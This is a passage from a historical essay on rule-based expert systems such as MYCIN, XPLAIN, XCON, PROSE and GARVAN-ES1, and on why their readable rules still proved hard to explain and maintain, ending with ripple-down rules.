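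Clancey did not think that writing the rules in these terms from the beginning would have worked. Doctors can seldom observe the intermediate stages of an infection, and often infer how an organism got in only after they have identified it. An expert usually goes straight from the evidence to a likely cause and turns to the underlying process when something is odd. If an organism from the mouth turns up in the heart, for instance, the expert asks about recent dental work. The direct links in MYCIN's rules were therefore part of what specialists know.

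Clancey's evidence is his own close study of the rules and his conversations with physicians. He does not report how much students learned from GUIDON, or whether fuller explanations would have taught them more. His findings about the rules do not depend on that, because anyone with the listing can check what the age condition in Rule 535 is for. That is also a point in favour of readable rules. Because the knowledge was in explicit pieces, Clancey could sort the conditions by purpose, draw the tree of goals and write a program to strip out the screening clauses. He grants at the end of his paper that the uniform format, although it had hidden so much, may have been an important asset, since it made MYCIN quick to build and test when little was known about how people reason.

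### Rebuilding MYCIN as NEOMYCIN

The same gaps made the program hard to change. MYCIN's concept of "significance" came over time to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. Rule authors went directly from a finding to significant disease, when it would have been clearer to go from the finding to evidence of infection, and from there to significance. Clancey called this drift concept broadening. It made the rules harder to revise but did not harm MYCIN's advice, because a rule worked as long as it influenced the right quantity. A test on patients would therefore not have exposed the problem. Reading the rules one at a time would not have exposed it either, since each makes sense under some meaning of "significance".

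Clancey reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN. Although he had the complete listing and had worked on the project for years, he still needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their conditions and rules were for.

NEOMYCIN had an explicit hierarchy of diseases and a separate set of metarules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge. One metarule directed the program to pursue a disease's unusual causes if it had any. When the program was considering bacterial meningitis, it looked up the unusual causes in the hierarchy and investigated them. The metarule did not mention meningitis, so it could also serve for other diseases. This design made much of MYCIN's hidden plan explicit, but the metarules ran in an order that favoured some lines of inquiry over others, and Clancey acknowledged that this preference was still implicit.

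By 1993 he had become less confident that better notation would solve the problem. He now saw concept broadening as inherent in how people revise their descriptions of a subject, and no longer thought a more principled design could prevent it. He also saw a drawback to making everything explicit. NEOMYCIN had a metarule for asking broad questions before narrow ones. Its designers could have replaced it with the exact circumstances in which broad questions help, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then have needed information about how rare each finding was and whether the doctor was in a hurry, and it might have failed to ask a broad question when one would have helped.

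In the 1970s Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He had thought that knowledge passed from experts into the program and from the program to students. He came to think that students also needed to know where a medical classification came from, what it glosses over, and how doctors settle disagreements about it. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would let students use MYCIN, then challenge them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

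Researchers sometimes call a system whose workings are visible a "glass box". Drawing on work by Etienne Wenger, Clancey wrote that this quality is "a relation between the design and the practices of a community", rather than something inherent in the system. Rule 535 was clear to Yu, who knew why each condition was there, but it misled a student who did not. Anyone who claims that a set of rules is readable therefore needs to say who can read it. The text still matters, because no community could learn to read MYCIN's rules if they were not written down. But rules can become less readable when the people who wrote them leave, even if nobody changes the rules.

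### XPLAIN: deriving the program from its reasons

William Swartout, at MIT, tried to prevent the reasons from being lost. He used the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that helped doctors set doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. The Advisor lowered the dose for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug.

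The original Advisor could translate its own code into English. If a doctor asked why it needed the level of calcium in the blood, its explanation listed the top goal of beginning therapy, the step of checking sensitivities, and the current step of checking sensitivity due to calcium. In the spring of 1979, Swartout sat with medical students and fellows as they used the program and recorded their questions. One of them asked why they should temporarily reduce the dose, as the program recommended. Swartout could explain that surgery was coming up and can increase sensitivity to the drug, but the program could not. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares the program to a recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

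His remedy was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advice program itself and records how it did so. It starts from a model of medical facts and a set of general treatment principles. The model includes the facts that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. One principle is to lower a drug's dose when the patient has a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as the drug. XPLAIN searches the model for such findings, identifies high calcium and low potassium, and writes a check for each. When a doctor asks why the program requests the potassium level, XPLAIN can show the causal link and the principle that led to the check.

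XPLAIN also has to determine whether a patient with both conditions needs one reduction or two. The code for calcium and the code for potassium don't determine this, so XPLAIN treats it as a separate problem to solve from medical knowledge. For digitalis, it makes both reductions. MYCIN used a general formula to resolve a similar question about alcoholic patients on steroids.

Deriving the program in this way exposed an error in the old one. The original Advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as one of the conditions that make the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. The program would print this step on request, and people had been able to read it for years, but they found the fault only when they had to justify the step. XPLAIN's principle applied only to conditions whose effects at least add to those of the drug, and myxedema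 did not qualify. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that he and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not increase sensitivity to it. The correction therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculated excretion.

That is one error in one program, and XPLAIN still left some knowledge unexplained. It had rewritten major parts of the Advisor but not all of it. When a calculation needed a number, such as the size of a reduction, the developer had to supply it, so the medical grounds for the number could be as obscure as before. The causal links in the model were only as good as the medicine behind them. XPLAIN also could not explain the conditions that limited when a principle applied, including the requirement about adding effects that had led Swartout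 to the mistake over myxedema.

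## XCON: how thousands of readable rules became hard to change

MYCIN's builders retired its rules before the program reached a hospital ward, but the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON from January 1980 to plan how its factories should assemble customers' orders. People had to update XCON's rules as DEC's products changed. XCON is therefore a good test of Davis and King's argument for rules, that people can add, change and delete them without upsetting the rest of the program.

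XCON began as R1, which John McDermott and his colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) concluded that refining and extending the knowledge in a rule-based system of this kind is "quite easy". Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that the program was becoming increasingly difficult to change. Judith Bachant was an insider who had written *R1 Revisited: Four Years in the Trenches* (AI Magazine, Vol. 5 No. 3, 1984) with McDermott.

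### Configuring a VAX

DEC sold its VAX-11/780 computer with so many options that most orders were one of a kind. Before technicians could assemble a system, somebody had to check the order for missing parts and draw diagrams showing where everything went. A typical system had about 90 components. DEC supported 420 different components, and McDermott estimated that whoever configured a system had to know about eight properties of each, such as its voltage. DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for the job.

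Configuration tasks are usually much harder than classification, where a program picks one answer or a few from a fixed list, according to Stefik's *Introduction to Knowledge Systems* (1995). A configuration program has to choose a whole set of parts and then arrange them. With only 20 kinds of part, there are more than a million possible sets, before counting the ways to arrange them.

The arrangement of components had its own rules. Circuit boards called modules plug into backplanes, which have four or nine slots and sit in a box. A box has room for five four-slot backplanes, and a nine-slot backplane can usually replace two of them, but not the second and third. McDermott explains in a footnote that the box has two power regulators, one for the first two positions and one for the rest, and that all the modules in a backplane must draw power from the same regulator. A rule that stated only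 the exception would not show that it depended on the power supply, so an engineer who redesigned the regulators would not know to look for it. Clancey found the same kind of gap in the tetracycline rule.

McDermott collected 480 rules from DEC's experts. Of these, 96 specified when to begin a subtask, such as assigning disk drives to their connections. The other 384 specified when and how to extend a partly finished configuration.

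### One rule, and the cycle that ran it

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, includes an English translation of one rule, which concerns a multiplexer, a module for connecting terminals. In simplified form it reads:

- If the current subtask is putting modules into the backplanes in a box, and
- the program has chosen a module to place, and
- that module is a multiplexer, and
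- it does not yet have panel space, and
- the type and number of slots it needs are known, and
- a backplane of the right type has that many slots free, and
- the load on that backplane and its position in the box are known,
- then begin the subtask of checking for panel space.

Someone who knew DEC's hardware could read this rule and say whether it was right. Most of its conditions concern the order of work, as in MYCIN's Rule 535. The hardware fact in the rule is that a multiplexer needs panel space as well as slots.

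McDermott wrote the program in OPS4, a language that ran such rules by forward chaining. In each pass, which he called a recognize-act cycle, the engine found the rules that matched and applied one of them. A cycle took about 150 milliseconds on average, and a typical order needed about 1,000 cycles. That comes to two and a half minutes, the processing time McDermott reports for late 1979.

On almost every cycle several rules matched, and the engine had to choose one, a step called conflict resolution. The choice often made no difference, as when it was between two identical parts. When it did matter, McDermott relied on the special-case strategy. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches and at least one more, the engine picks the more specific rule, on the assumption that it was written for that situation. This lets a builder add an exception without editing the general rule.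 *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, a set of lecture notes, warns that nobody can completely control the order of execution in a rule system.

XCON never went back to undo a step. McDermott had expected to need rules for detecting a wrong configuration and correcting it. He found that if the rules contained enough knowledge, the program could make an acceptable choice at each step the first time, and he saw no need for it to check components after placing them. This made XCON fast and fairly simple. It also meant that XCON did not catch errors caused by wrong or missing rules, so it was usually a person who found them in the finished diagrams.

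### Finding the missing rules

The first version of XCON, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. After seeing how it handled harder ones, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

Almost all of this came from mistakes. DEC's experts reviewed the program's configurations and discussed any faults with McDermott, who typically came away with one rule to correct the fault and several more about related situations. He concluded that the experts could supply missing knowledge only when a mistake showed them what was missing. For two subtasks, they swore that they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as ordinary program code. They had left things out, and he later replaced the code with rules.

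In October and November 1979, DEC gave XCON its 50 most recent orders, and six experts examined the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than DEC's human configurers normally worked out. The experts were extremely impressed and thought XCON was likely to do better than people, who have lapses of attention, and DEC put it into use.

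DEC expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long, but from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders it processed. McDermott divides the causes into five roughly equal groups: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data people had typed in, and complaints that turned out to be mistaken. If each report concerned a different order, the first three groups mean that about 24% of orders exposed a real fault in XCON's rules or its list of parts. In the earlier test, XCON made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, so at most 24% of those orders were affected. The comparison is rough, and orders had become more complex in the meantime, but fixing every fault from the test does not seem to have made XCON much more reliable on later orders. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the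 possible orders.

Reading the rules would have been a poor way to find these faults. A missing rule does not appear in the listing, and the experts who might have noticed its absence had insisted that nothing was missing. A wrong rule can be read, but DEC's staff found those from the problem reports too. The rules' readability helped later, when someone had to work out what to change.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

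The program did not grow steadily. The figures below up to 1980 are McDermott's. The next two come from *R1 And Beyond*, in which Polit, a DEC employee, describes how the company took over the program. The last comes from Soloway and colleagues.

| Date | Rules (approx.) | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations added |
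| Mid-1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer language, OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and missing knowledge added |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC's own staff take over maintenance |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year |

(The 480 rules that McDermott reported in April 1980 were only those about configuration. The September 1979 version also had about 100 that checked whether a subtask was finished and about 50 that looked up parts.)

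The number of rules fell in 1980 because McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting the program. They did so partly because a year of piecemeal additions had left it with redundant rules, roundabout solutions, and groups of rules that a single general rule could replace. The new version did more with a third fewer rules. McDermott, who a year earlier had called extending such a system quite easy, was surprised by how much smaller it was. He concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit is likely to make a knowledge base "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand. He saw no alternative, since the experts supplied their knowledge bit by bit, and he expected that XCON would need at least one more rewrite.

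He still believed that, and he had evidence for it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which its builders had considered one of its main purposes. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and XCON configured the complete system for each. The factory preferred to assemble what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use XCON's diagrams for these orders. McDermott and two people at DEC added a second pass that left out any component whose required parts were missing. The change took less than a person-month and about 50 rules.

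Next, the factory wanted XCON to follow special guidelines for customers buying many nearly identical systems. This took about 100 rules, each of which applied at a relevant point and altered the facts to suit the customer, after which the ordinary rules continued as usual. Nobody had planned for either function, but McDermott reports that both were added with "virtually no change to the rules already there".

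That is a success for modularity. But the second set of additions worked by altering the facts that the older rules would later match, so an older rule's effect changed for certain customers even though its text stayed the same. The builders intended this change, but rules can also affect each other this way when nobody intends it.

### A correct rule that breaks an old one

The rules in this example are invented, and much simpler than XCON's. They fill a cabinet whose power supply can deliver 10 amps.

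1. If a disk drive is waiting for a place, then put it on a free shelf and add its current to the cabinet's total.
2. If the cabinet's total is over 10 amps, then add a second power supply to the order.

Suppose the total is 7 amps and a drive that draws 5 amps has not yet been placed. Rule 1 fires and puts the drive on a shelf, which raises the total to 12 amps. Rule 2 then matches and adds a second power supply, which is correct.

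Now suppose the manufacturer introduces a drive so heavy that the cabinet could tip over unless the drive is at the bottom. An engineer adds a rule:

3. If a disk drive is waiting for a place and it is the heavy model, then put it on the bottom shelf.

The next order is the same, except that the waiting drive is the heavy model, which also draws 5 amps. Rules 1 and 3 both match. Rule 3 matches the same fact as Rule 1 and one more, so the engine picks Rule 3. The drive goes on the bottom shelf, where it belongs. It is no longer waiting for a place, so Rule 1 no longer matches, and nothing adds the 5 amps to the total. The total stays at 7 and Rule 2 never fires. The order leaves with one 10-amp supply for equipment that draws 12 amps.

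Rule 3 is correct as a statement about drives, and a hardware expert would approve it. Rule 2 is also correct and unchanged. The problem arises because Rule 1 did two jobs and Rule 3 took over only one of them. To avoid this, the engineer would have to read Rule 1 while writing Rule 3, notice Rule 1's second job, and realise that another rule depended on it. A trace of the program's reasoning would not help much afterwards, because it would list only the two or three rules that fired, and the problem is a rule that did not fire.

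The repair is simple once someone has found the fault. The engineer can move the second job into a separate rule, which adds the current of any drive that has a place and is not yet in the total. Every rule for placing drives will then work with it, including any added later. But whoever wrote Rule 1 had no reason to separate the two jobs when there was only one way to place a drive.

McDermott mentions the mechanism in parentheses, writing that an applicable rule will fire unless a more specific rule fires first and changes the situation so that the general one no longer applies. He was describing a useful feature, which lets an exception override a default. His breakdown of the 1980 problem reports has no category for exceptions that overrode too much, so it does not show how often this happened at DEC.

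### Nineteen million pairs

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. Between December 1980 and 1987, XCON grew from 850 rules to 6,200, an increase of about 7 times, while the number of possible pairs of rules grew from 360,825 to 19,216,900, an increase of about 53 times.

Most of these pairs are harmless, because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask. The first condition of the multiplexer rule is a label naming its subtask. The rule can match only while XCON is putting modules into backplanes, so it never competes with a rule for laying out cabinets on the customer's floor. If there were 100 subtasks with 62 rules each, only 189,100 pairs would share a label, about 1% of the total, and an engineer adding a rule could look for competitors among 62 rules instead of 6,200.

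However, one subtask can affect another through the facts it leaves behind. The VAX used adaptors to connect its processor to groups of other devices. According to McDermott, an order with more than three adaptors needed an extra cabinet. If a new rule in one subtask raises the number of adaptors from three to four, a rule in another subtask should add a cabinet, which then takes up space on the floor plan. These changes may all be correct, but nobody could foresee them by reading only the subtask with the new rule. Stefik lists such threshold effects among the difficulties for any program that builds a configuration step by step.

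The labels also made the rules less self-contained. McDermott used them partly to keep rules short, because a rule for a particular subtask can depend on what earlier subtasks have done without restating it. This makes each rule easier to read, but if someone later changes an earlier subtask, the rule's text may not show that it depended on the old version. Davis and King had warned that a rule can explain a step only if it contains all the context a reader needs, but XCON's builders had a good practical reason to leave some of it out.

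### Who could change XCON

In 1980, DEC planned a group of 12 people. Five of them would maintain and develop the program, three would collect data on parts, and three would work on introducing XCON around the company. Some of the maintainers had almost no programming experience. McDermott writes that they needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, and could then change the rules appropriately whenever a fault appeared.

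Polit, however, recalls that most of the group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and that none of them knew the language. He says they needed about a year, and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. The two accounts are compatible if learning to read and write rules takes three months, and learning what a thousand existing rules do together takes much longer. Polit does not offer this explanation himself. He concluded that DEC had "learned the hard way" that an expert system needs specially trained maintainers, and that maintenance is probably its largest cost.

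The same thing happened with XSEL, a companion program that helped sales staff choose parts for a customer and then passed the order to XCON. Carnegie Mellon built and delivered it to DEC, but XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so DEC had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. This was a modest investment for a large manufacturer, but much more than would have been needed if a specialist could simply read the rules and correct them, as people had hoped.

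By 1987 the maintainers also had far more to do. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, someone has to change about 12 every working day. Much of this work came from changes to DEC's products rather than mistakes in the rules. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, AT&T, 1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in XCON changed each year. A configuration program is of little use for a new product until someone has added that product to it, so the timetable depends on the product designers, not the people who maintain the rules.

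It is therefore hard to say how much of XCON's trouble came from the way rules interact. Any program that had to absorb so many changes would have been expensive to maintain, and DEC's attempts to write a conventional program of the same scope had failed, so there was none to compare it with. XCON's history does show that rules can be readable and still be hard to change when there are thousands of them.

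### RIME: the same knowledge in a stricter form

DEC responded by designing another rule language, RIME, for easier maintenance, and its staff began to write XCON's successor in it. The company kept using rules, and it did not think XCON's advice was bad. Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but say the program was increasingly hard to change.

*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare". Drawing on DEC's experience, it argues that one of the main difficulties with a large set of rules is that nobody has properly specified what each rule is for. In the cabinet example, Rule 1 both placed drives and kept track of power, but its text did not present these as separate functions that other rules might rely on. RIME was meant to impose more of this kind of order. According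 to Wright and colleagues, DEC found the product knowledge too complex for any one person to maintain, and it developed ways to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise.

Soloway and colleagues evaluated how much easier the new version might be to maintain. DEC was still writing it, so their study could not show how easy the new rules would be to maintain after several years of changes.

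Yen and colleagues had their own remedy, a system called CLASP, in which the builder states conflict resolution explicitly. Their example is a program that displays a car's status. One rule warns the driver if a tire is low, and another warns if the brake fluid is low. If both conditions hold, an engine that picks only one rule will not warn the driver about the other problem. Whether to pick one rule or use them all is part of the knowledge about the task, but it does not appear in either rule. In CLASP, the builder attaches that decision to the operation that displays the status, where a maintainer can read it.

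CLASP also uses the meaning of two candidates' conditions to work out which is more specific. One candidate is more specific than another only if the other applies whenever the first does. This makes the choice easier to predict, but it would not have fixed the cabinet example, because Rule 3 is still more specific than Rule 1 and would still take over. The builder would have to recognise that the two rules were not simply alternatives. By default, CLASP breaks any remaining tie in favour of the most recently defined candidate, so an addition can still displace something older.

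### What DEC got for its trouble

XCON was useful to DEC for years. Polit describes it as an integral part of the manufacturing process and far superior to the version that arrived in 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, states that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95–98%, and gives an unattributed estimate that it was saving the company $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, and the savings estimate depends on what DEC would have done without XCON. But if the accuracy figure is roughly right, the share of orders with errors fell from about one in four to at most one in 20, while the program grew several times larger.

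XCON became more reliable over the same years in which it became harder to change. Staff checked its output against real orders and reported errors, and trained people then corrected the rules. McDermott called the reports an extremely valuable way of finding gaps, since they amounted to a continuous test. Explicit rules made these corrections possible, as defenders of symbolic methods can fairly point out. XCON stayed reliable only as long as DEC kept paying people to check and correct it.

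### AT&T's answer: describe the product

The AT&T team that built PROSE, a configurator for telephone equipment, had studied XCON's history. The first product PROSE configured was the DACS IV-2000, a switching system of up to nine cabinets that could cost more than a million dollars. Before PROSE, a manual specification usually took seven to 14 days to reach the factory. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, so PROSE faced the same maintenance problem as XCON.

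Wright and colleagues dealt with it by making PROSE's knowledge base mostly a description of what a legal product looks like, whereas an XCON rule specifies what the engine should do next. For example, one kind of shelf has seven slots, which it shares between circuit packs that carry signals and packs that monitor them. The knowledge base limits the number of signal packs to 7 minus the number of monitoring packs. If a customer asks for two monitoring packs and six signal packs, in either order, the software detects the contradiction.

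Adding a constraint of this kind can rule out configurations that were legal before, but it cannot stop another constraint from applying. For example, one constraint could be that the equipment in a cabinet must not draw more current than its power supplies deliver. It would hold wherever the heavy drive went and whichever rule had put it there. The team could also use the same constraints to check a configuration that a customer had worked out by hand, whereas XCON's rules were instructions for building one from an order.

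PROSE's builders found that its language, C-Classic, flagged many inconsistencies as soon as they entered new knowledge and caught others during testing. Such a check detects only statements that conflict. If an engineer mistakenly entered that a shelf had eight slots, and nothing else in the knowledge base depended on that number, the check would miss the error.

Reading the knowledge base helped with errors of that sort. A product expert usually joined the developers when they inspected it, and often cleared up a misunderstanding about how customers could order the product. The experts needed only a little help with the notation, because most statements were close to the way they already thought about the equipment. They could check a statement about slots against the shelf without knowing when the engine would use it or which other statements the engine might use first.

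This approach suited a product that AT&T's engineers had already documented in detail. The language was kept limited to allow automatic checks. It had no way to express "not" and only a restricted form of "or", although the team had not run into major problems as a result. Better notation could not slow the pace of new products, and to keep up, the developers depended on the designers to tell them early what was going to change.

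## GARVAN-ES1: why experts' rules never settled

About half of XCON's rules changed each year, but DEC's products were changing too. GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests for a laboratory in Sydney. The laboratory's staff had to keep changing the rules for years, even though its equipment stayed the same. Paul Compton, who worked on the system, came to think the rules kept needing changes because of how experts explain themselves.

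### The bottleneck

*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, traces the knowledge acquisition bottleneck to DENDRAL. In the earliest version, the fact that carbon has an atomic weight of 12 was part of a LISP function called WEIGHT, so a programmer had to change the function to add an element or isotope. Separating the knowledge from the code solved that problem, but somebody still had to get it out of a specialist. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's leaders, called this the bottleneck in building such programs.

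A "knowledge engineer" usually interviewed the specialist and turned the answers into rules. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, point out that this assumes the knowledge exists and that the builders can find an expert who has it and can put it into words. They were working on methods for designing computer chips, where they could not rely on any of these assumptions.

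Michalski and Chilausky (1999) tested whether an expert's own account is the best source of rules. In *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules Versus Computer Induction from Examples*, first published in 1980, they compared two sets of rules for telling 15 soybean diseases apart. One set came from a plant pathologist. A learning program produced the other from 290 plants whose disease was already known, each described by 35 features such as the weather and the state of the leaves. On 340 other plants, the program's rules put the right disease first in 97.6% of cases and the expert's rules in 71.8%.

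Both sets consisted of if-then rules that a person could read, so the result is not an argument against rules. The pathologist probably knew things that his rules left out, so the result also doesn't show that he misdiagnosed more than a quarter of the plants he saw. Machine-learning researchers concluded that experts are better at supplying examples of good decisions than at formulating the rules behind them.

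The size of the gap is less certain. The 290 plants and the 340 plants came from the same collection, so the learning program could pick up peculiarities of those records that the pathologist had no reason to put in his rules. A researcher who went back to the study in 1992 found problems with two of the expert's rules, and the data file that Michalski sent him was clearly not the one used in 1980. Learning from examples also needs hundreds of diagnosed cases, and somebody has to choose the features that describe them.

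### Thyroid reports in Sydney

The thyroid gland releases two hormones, T4 (thyroxine) and T3, and a pituitary hormone, TSH, controls their release. In the simplest cases, high T4 and T3 with very low TSH mean an overactive thyroid, or thyrotoxicosis, and low T4 with high TSH means an underactive one. Pregnancy, other illnesses and thyroxine tablets make the results harder to interpret. GARVAN-ES1 took the laboratory's measurements, along with whatever the doctor had written on the request form, and printed a comment such as "consistent with thyrotoxicosis". The system went into routine use in 1984 and interpreted about 6,000 sets of results a year.

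GARVAN-ES1's developers reported that experts accepted about 96% of its interpretations at the start and 99.7% after about four years of corrections. At 6,000 reports a year, that would reduce the unacceptable ones from about 240 to 18. By then the program had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and had become difficult to maintain.

Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, reports that there was always another major insight to add or major error to correct. He plotted the size of the knowledge base over time and found that either a straight line or a logarithmic curve would fit. He took a straight line to mean that the rules were not converging, and a logarithmic curve to mean that they were slowly approaching the truth. A logarithmic curve never levels off, so even the better outcome would not have given the laboratory a finished program. The laboratory retired GARVAN-ES1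 before there was enough data to tell which fit was right.

He also reproduces Rule 22310, which the developers maintained for three years. The first version had seven checks, and a doctor could have approved it at a glance. It reported thyrotoxicosis if the results showed any of three patterns of raised hormone, the patient was not taking thyroxine and had not had thyroid surgery, and the form mentioned either an overactive thyroid or drugs for one.

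The later version appears in an archived listing, *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), which does not name the system but matches the published rule in number and wording. The rule has 30 checks, nested up to six brackets deep. One half covers patients with very high hormone levels and no TSH result, and applies only if the doctor's form mentions none of seven things, including an overactive thyroid. The other half covers several further patterns, some of which require the form to mention an overactive thyroid or drugs for one. A doctor's mention of an overactive thyroid thus counts towards the diagnosis in one half and prevents it in the other.

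This makes some sense, because a doctor's suspicion can make up for a less extreme result. But suppose a patient has very high T4, slightly low T3 and no TSH result. If the form is blank, Rule 22310 reports thyrotoxicosis. If the doctor has written "hyperthyroid" (an overactive thyroid), the rule does not fire, and no other rule in the listing seems to fit her. Nothing in the text shows whether somebody intended this. To notice it, a reader would have to think of that particular patient and then check her against every other rule.

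Other faults are easier to see and matter less. One clause in Rule 10550 requires the same measurement to be both missing and normal, which is impossible. The rule's author evidently meant to name a different measurement the second time. The mistake is harmless because Rule 10540 already covers the patients the clause was meant for.

Some of the listing has nothing to do with medicine. The rules look for "throxin" and "thryoxin" as well as "thyroxin", and for "guaves" and "gaves" as well as "graves", to recognise what doctors wrote on the forms (Graves' disease is a common cause of an overactive thyroid). Another rule treats everyone over 70 as ill. Five rules have the remark "possibly wrong see ken" beside them, which doesn't explain the possible error to a reader who can't ask Ken.

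### Reasons that depend on the question

Compton and Jansen examined these maintenance problems in a 1990 paper. They concluded that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the situation in which they are asked for it. It is accurate and adequate in that situation, but problems arise when a knowledge engineer takes it out of context and stores it as a general rule.

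Suppose a pathologist says that a patient's thyroid is overactive. If a colleague thinks the patient is healthy, she points out the high T4. If another colleague suspects that the patient is taking thyroxine tablets, she says that the form lists no such treatment. Both answers are good, but neither is a complete rule for diagnosing the disease, and she may not have considered either when she read the results. A knowledge engineer who writes down the first answer gets a rule that fails for every patient on thyroxine. The expert then supplies the second answer and the engineer adds it to the rule, but the new rule fails for another kind of patient. Rule 22310 looks very much like the product of this process.

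Interviewing the expert for longer would not necessarily have helped. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, a later paper on the same line of work, points out that a practical system covers a huge number of possible data patterns, most of which may never occur. Builders can't ask about all of them, and when they ask an expert about a pattern outside his experience, the answer tends to be speculative.

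Menzies cites a study by Mildred Shaw in which geological experts built knowledge bases on the same subject, reviewed one another's, and reviewed their own twelve weeks later. One expert understood only three-fifths of her own knowledge base. She understood 31.2% of a colleague's and agreed with 8.3% of it. Menzies picked these figures as examples, so other pairs of experts may have done better, but they count against the view that an expert has a fixed set of rules that someone can simply copy out.

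The continual growth of GARVAN-ES1 is weaker evidence for Compton and Jansen's account than it seems. Menzies also describes an experiment by Jason Catlett, in which a program learned decision trees for eleven problems from either all the available examples or a random half of them. The full set always gave a more accurate tree, but on average the error fell by only 0.97% while the tree grew by 53%. The trees kept growing for small gains in accuracy even though no expert was justifying anything to the program, so rare cases may be enough to explain why a knowledge base never stops growing. Compton and Jansen's account also explains why an expert who has given a sound reason has to qualify it as soon as the next patient arrives.

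Some philosophers went further and argued that nobody can put expertise into rules at all. Compton and Jansen kept the rules but changed how experts add them.

### Ripple-down rules

Their method, ripple-down rules, keeps each of the expert's reasons in the context in which she gave it. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues state in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that when a program reaches a wrong conclusion, the rule that corrects it should apply only in the context of that mistake. The plant nursery described at the beginning can start over with this method and no rules.

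The first customer brings a peace lily with yellow leaves and wet soil, in a pot with a drainage hole. The program has no advice, so the grower supplies some and picks out the features that justify it. This becomes Rule 1: if the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, water the plant less. The program stores the lily's details with the rule. Compton and his colleagues call such a stored example a cornerstone case.

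The next plant is a papyrus with yellow leaves, wet soil and no drainage hole. Rule 1 fires and gives the wrong advice, since a papyrus grows well in standing water. The grower enters the right advice, which is to leave the plant alone, without editing Rule 1. The program then lists the differences between the papyrus and the lily: the papyrus is a marsh plant, and its pot has no hole. She only has to choose the difference that matters. The program attaches Rule 2 to Rule 1 as an exception and stores the papyrus with Rule 2.

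Then somebody brings another papyrus, this one with a white crust of fertiliser on the soil. Rule 1 and its exception, Rule 2, both fit, so the program advises leaving the plant alone, but the grower would rinse the soil. The crust distinguishes this plant from the first papyrus, so it becomes the condition of Rule 3, an exception to Rule 2.

The last customer has a geranium with green leaves, dry soil and a white crust. Rule 1 does not fit, and there is nothing else to try, so the grower adds Rule 4 as an alternative to Rule 1. The program now contains:

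- Rule 1: if the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then water the plant less (peace lily).
  - Rule 2, except: if it is a marsh plant, then leave it alone (first papyrus).
    - Rule 3, except: if there is a white crust, then rinse the soil (second papyrus).
- Rule 4, otherwise: if there is a white crust, then rinse the soil (geranium).

When a plant fits a rule, the program looks only at that rule's exceptions. Otherwise, it goes on to the next alternative. The last rule that fitted gives the advice. In an ordinary set of rules, a new rule about marsh plants might interfere with any other rule. Here it can affect only plants that have already reached Rule 1, and the program can check it against the lily immediately.

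This check covers only stored cases. Suppose the program had once correctly told the owner of a marsh marigold to water it less. Nobody stored that case, because the advice was right. Rule 2 would now reverse the advice, and the grower would not find out until a similar plant came in.

The method also leads to repetition. Rules 3 and 4 contain the same piece of knowledge, because a plant that goes down one branch is never checked against the rules on another. A peace lily with yellow leaves, wet soil and a white crust would still get the advice in Rule 1, so the grower would have to enter the point about the crust a third time. Compton and colleagues acknowledge the problem but cite several studies in which there was less repetition than one might expect.

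### PEIRS

The group first rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, replacing the 650 rules with about 550 simpler ones. The developers could then add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day.

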